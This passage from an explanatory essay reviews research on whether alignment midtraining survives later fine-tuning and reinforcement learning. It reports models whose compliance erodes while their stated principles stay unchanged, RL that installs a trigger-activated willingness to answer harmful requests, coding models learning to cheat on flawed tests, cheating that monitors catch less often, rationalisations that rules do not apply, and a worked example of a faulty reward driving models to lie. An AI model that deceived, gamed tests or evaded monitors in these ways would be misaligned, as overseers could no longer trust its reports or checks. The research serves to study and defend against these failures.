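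When the researchers later made the two principles conflict, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. Midtraining had determined which principle each model learned from examples that fitted both. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning after replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite principle. The first model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose profit only 46% of the time.

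More midtraining did not solve the problem. The team varied the amount from 1 million to 1 billion tokens, across several models, and found that the mix of fine-tuning examples affected behaviour more than the amount of midtraining did. Varying the price of the crew that the rules required showed the damage more clearly. Before training on the conflicting examples, the charter model kept following the rules even when that crew became much more expensive, but afterwards its compliance fell steeply as the price rose.

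This change did not show in the model's conversation. The model could still explain the charter, and it stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as before. A developer who checked only the model's answers about its principles would have missed the change.

A developer who controls all the fine-tuning data can try to keep conflicting examples out, but 2% is a hard standard to meet when contractors or other models write the answers. InstructGPT's contractors disagreed with one another in over a quarter of their comparisons. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model has even less control over the data.

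To test rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated, the researchers fine-tuned one version on examples of only five of the charter's seven clauses. Midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The gain was smaller when the midtraining documents described those clauses without showing a dispatcher apply them. Tagged corpora may do better here because they contain many demonstrations.

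Most of these results come from one training run per setting on an invented task, and the researchers acknowledge that frontier developers may have better training methods. But they reproduced the main finding across several model sizes, and tagging would carry much the same risk. If 2% of the fine-tuning answers after the good token were deceptive, those answers would be direct evidence to the model that deception can follow the good token.

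### What later rewards can undo

Developers can at least read fine-tuning examples before training on them. In RL, the model finds rewarded behaviours by trial and error, and some of these may conflict with what it learned earlier.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test on a model the size of o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model. OpenAI midtrained one copy on about 340 million tokens of Tice's stories about well-behaved AI and another on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and left a third unchanged. All three then received supervised fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, but no safety training, which might have hidden the effect of the stories.

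On Tice's multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than Tice's team found. The pattern disappeared in more realistic tests. On most of the chat tests, the two midtrained models behaved about equally well, and both matched or beat the model without midtraining. When the models acted as agents, their average scores were not significantly different. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of story may have made alignment a more prominent idea, however the AI in the story behaved. It also notes that 340 million tokens may be too few and that the effect of an earlier intervention might last longer.

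Baines and colleagues saw a similar loss when they replaced supervised fine-tuning with RL on another model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B. The same choice always satisfied both the charter and profit, so the reward never favoured profit over the charter. After supervised fine-tuning, charter midtraining raised compliance by 34 percentage points over a control model. After RL without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and all the models chose profit slightly more than half the time. Models that reasoned first kept more of the effect, but they sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still chose the cheapest crew.

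Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, went further and rewarded behaviour that earlier training had forbidden. They began with gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and taught it a short constitution with rules to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The constitution also included two harmless preferences, for certain cheeses and for American companies, which made it easy to check how much the model had learned. They trained the model on synthetic documents about the rules, then fine-tuned it on answers that followed them, and finally used RL with a judge that rewarded compliance. They call the results character-trained models.

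They then ran RL in which a judge rewarded helpful answers to harmful requests only when a particular trigger was present. Without the trigger, the reward still favoured refusal. The table shows how often the models gave seriously harmful answers to new requests with the trigger.

| Model | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | 82% | about the same |
| Character-trained | 60% | nearly as high as the original |
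| Character-trained, with the constitution still rewarded on other prompts | lower than 60% | 65% |

The original model had started at 8%. Character training slowed the change but didn't prevent it. Even continuing to reward the model for following the constitution on other prompts only slowed the change further. Leaving the rule against harm out of the constitution made little difference to the delay, so the delay didn't come from that rule. Reminding the trained models of their constitution did not bring the refusals back.

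In the second test, Khursheed and colleagues used coding environments with flaws that allowed cheating. The original model's cheating rate on a set of impossible programming tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models also learned to cheat. This test is closer to what might happen by accident, because developers can reward cheating without intending to.

Some effects of the character training lasted. On short writing tasks that were easy to game, the character-trained models still cheated less than the original model after the coding RL. After the RL on harmful requests, their rate of lying on a separate honesty test barely rose, while the original model's rose more. But the preference for American companies often faded. So the opposing reward did the most damage to the behaviour it targeted and left some of the training's other effects in place.

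In the character-trained models, 92% of harmful answers followed reasoning that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% in the original model. In one case, the reasoning described a home-made blade as "just a small weapon". Monitors also caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' cheating in the coding tasks. Giving reasons for the rules had helped Li's models avoid this kind of excuse, but it made little difference here.

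These results concern one 20-billion-parameter model and a reward chosen to oppose its training. RL that rewards good behaviour can have the opposite effect. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. They report that the models improved on dozens of tests and that the improvements persisted under adversarial pressure. Khursheed and colleagues report that these models also resisted harmful fine-tuning better than a comparison model trained with the same computing power. Anthropic's constitutional documents also kept their effect through RL, but that RL rewarded harmlessness, so both stages encouraged the same kind of behaviour.

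None of these experiments used a model with behaviour tags from pretraining. The formula for the optimum of KL-penalised RL suggests what might happen to one. Suppose that, without tags, 2% of a chatbot's answers in some context are lies, and that the good token reduces this to 0.2%. A faulty reward model scores each lie one point above an honest answer, and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the optimum, RL multiplies the odds of a lie by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The untagged model then lies 99.8% of the time and the tagged one 97.8%. With the tag, RL has to multiply the odds by another factor of ten to reach the same rate of lying, which delays the change but does not prevent it. With $\beta=1$, the multiplier is only 2.7, and the model would lie about 0.5% of the time with the tag and 5% without it.

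The deceit tag could also fail as a warning, because during RL the model normally writes only after the good token and is not trained to predict the tag before its new lies. A developer could maintain the link between the tag and deception by mixing tagged text into the RL stage, as Maini and colleagues did with tagged examples in instruction tuning. But if the reward still favours the lies, the model may learn to recognise deception in the tagged text and continue to produce it after the good token.
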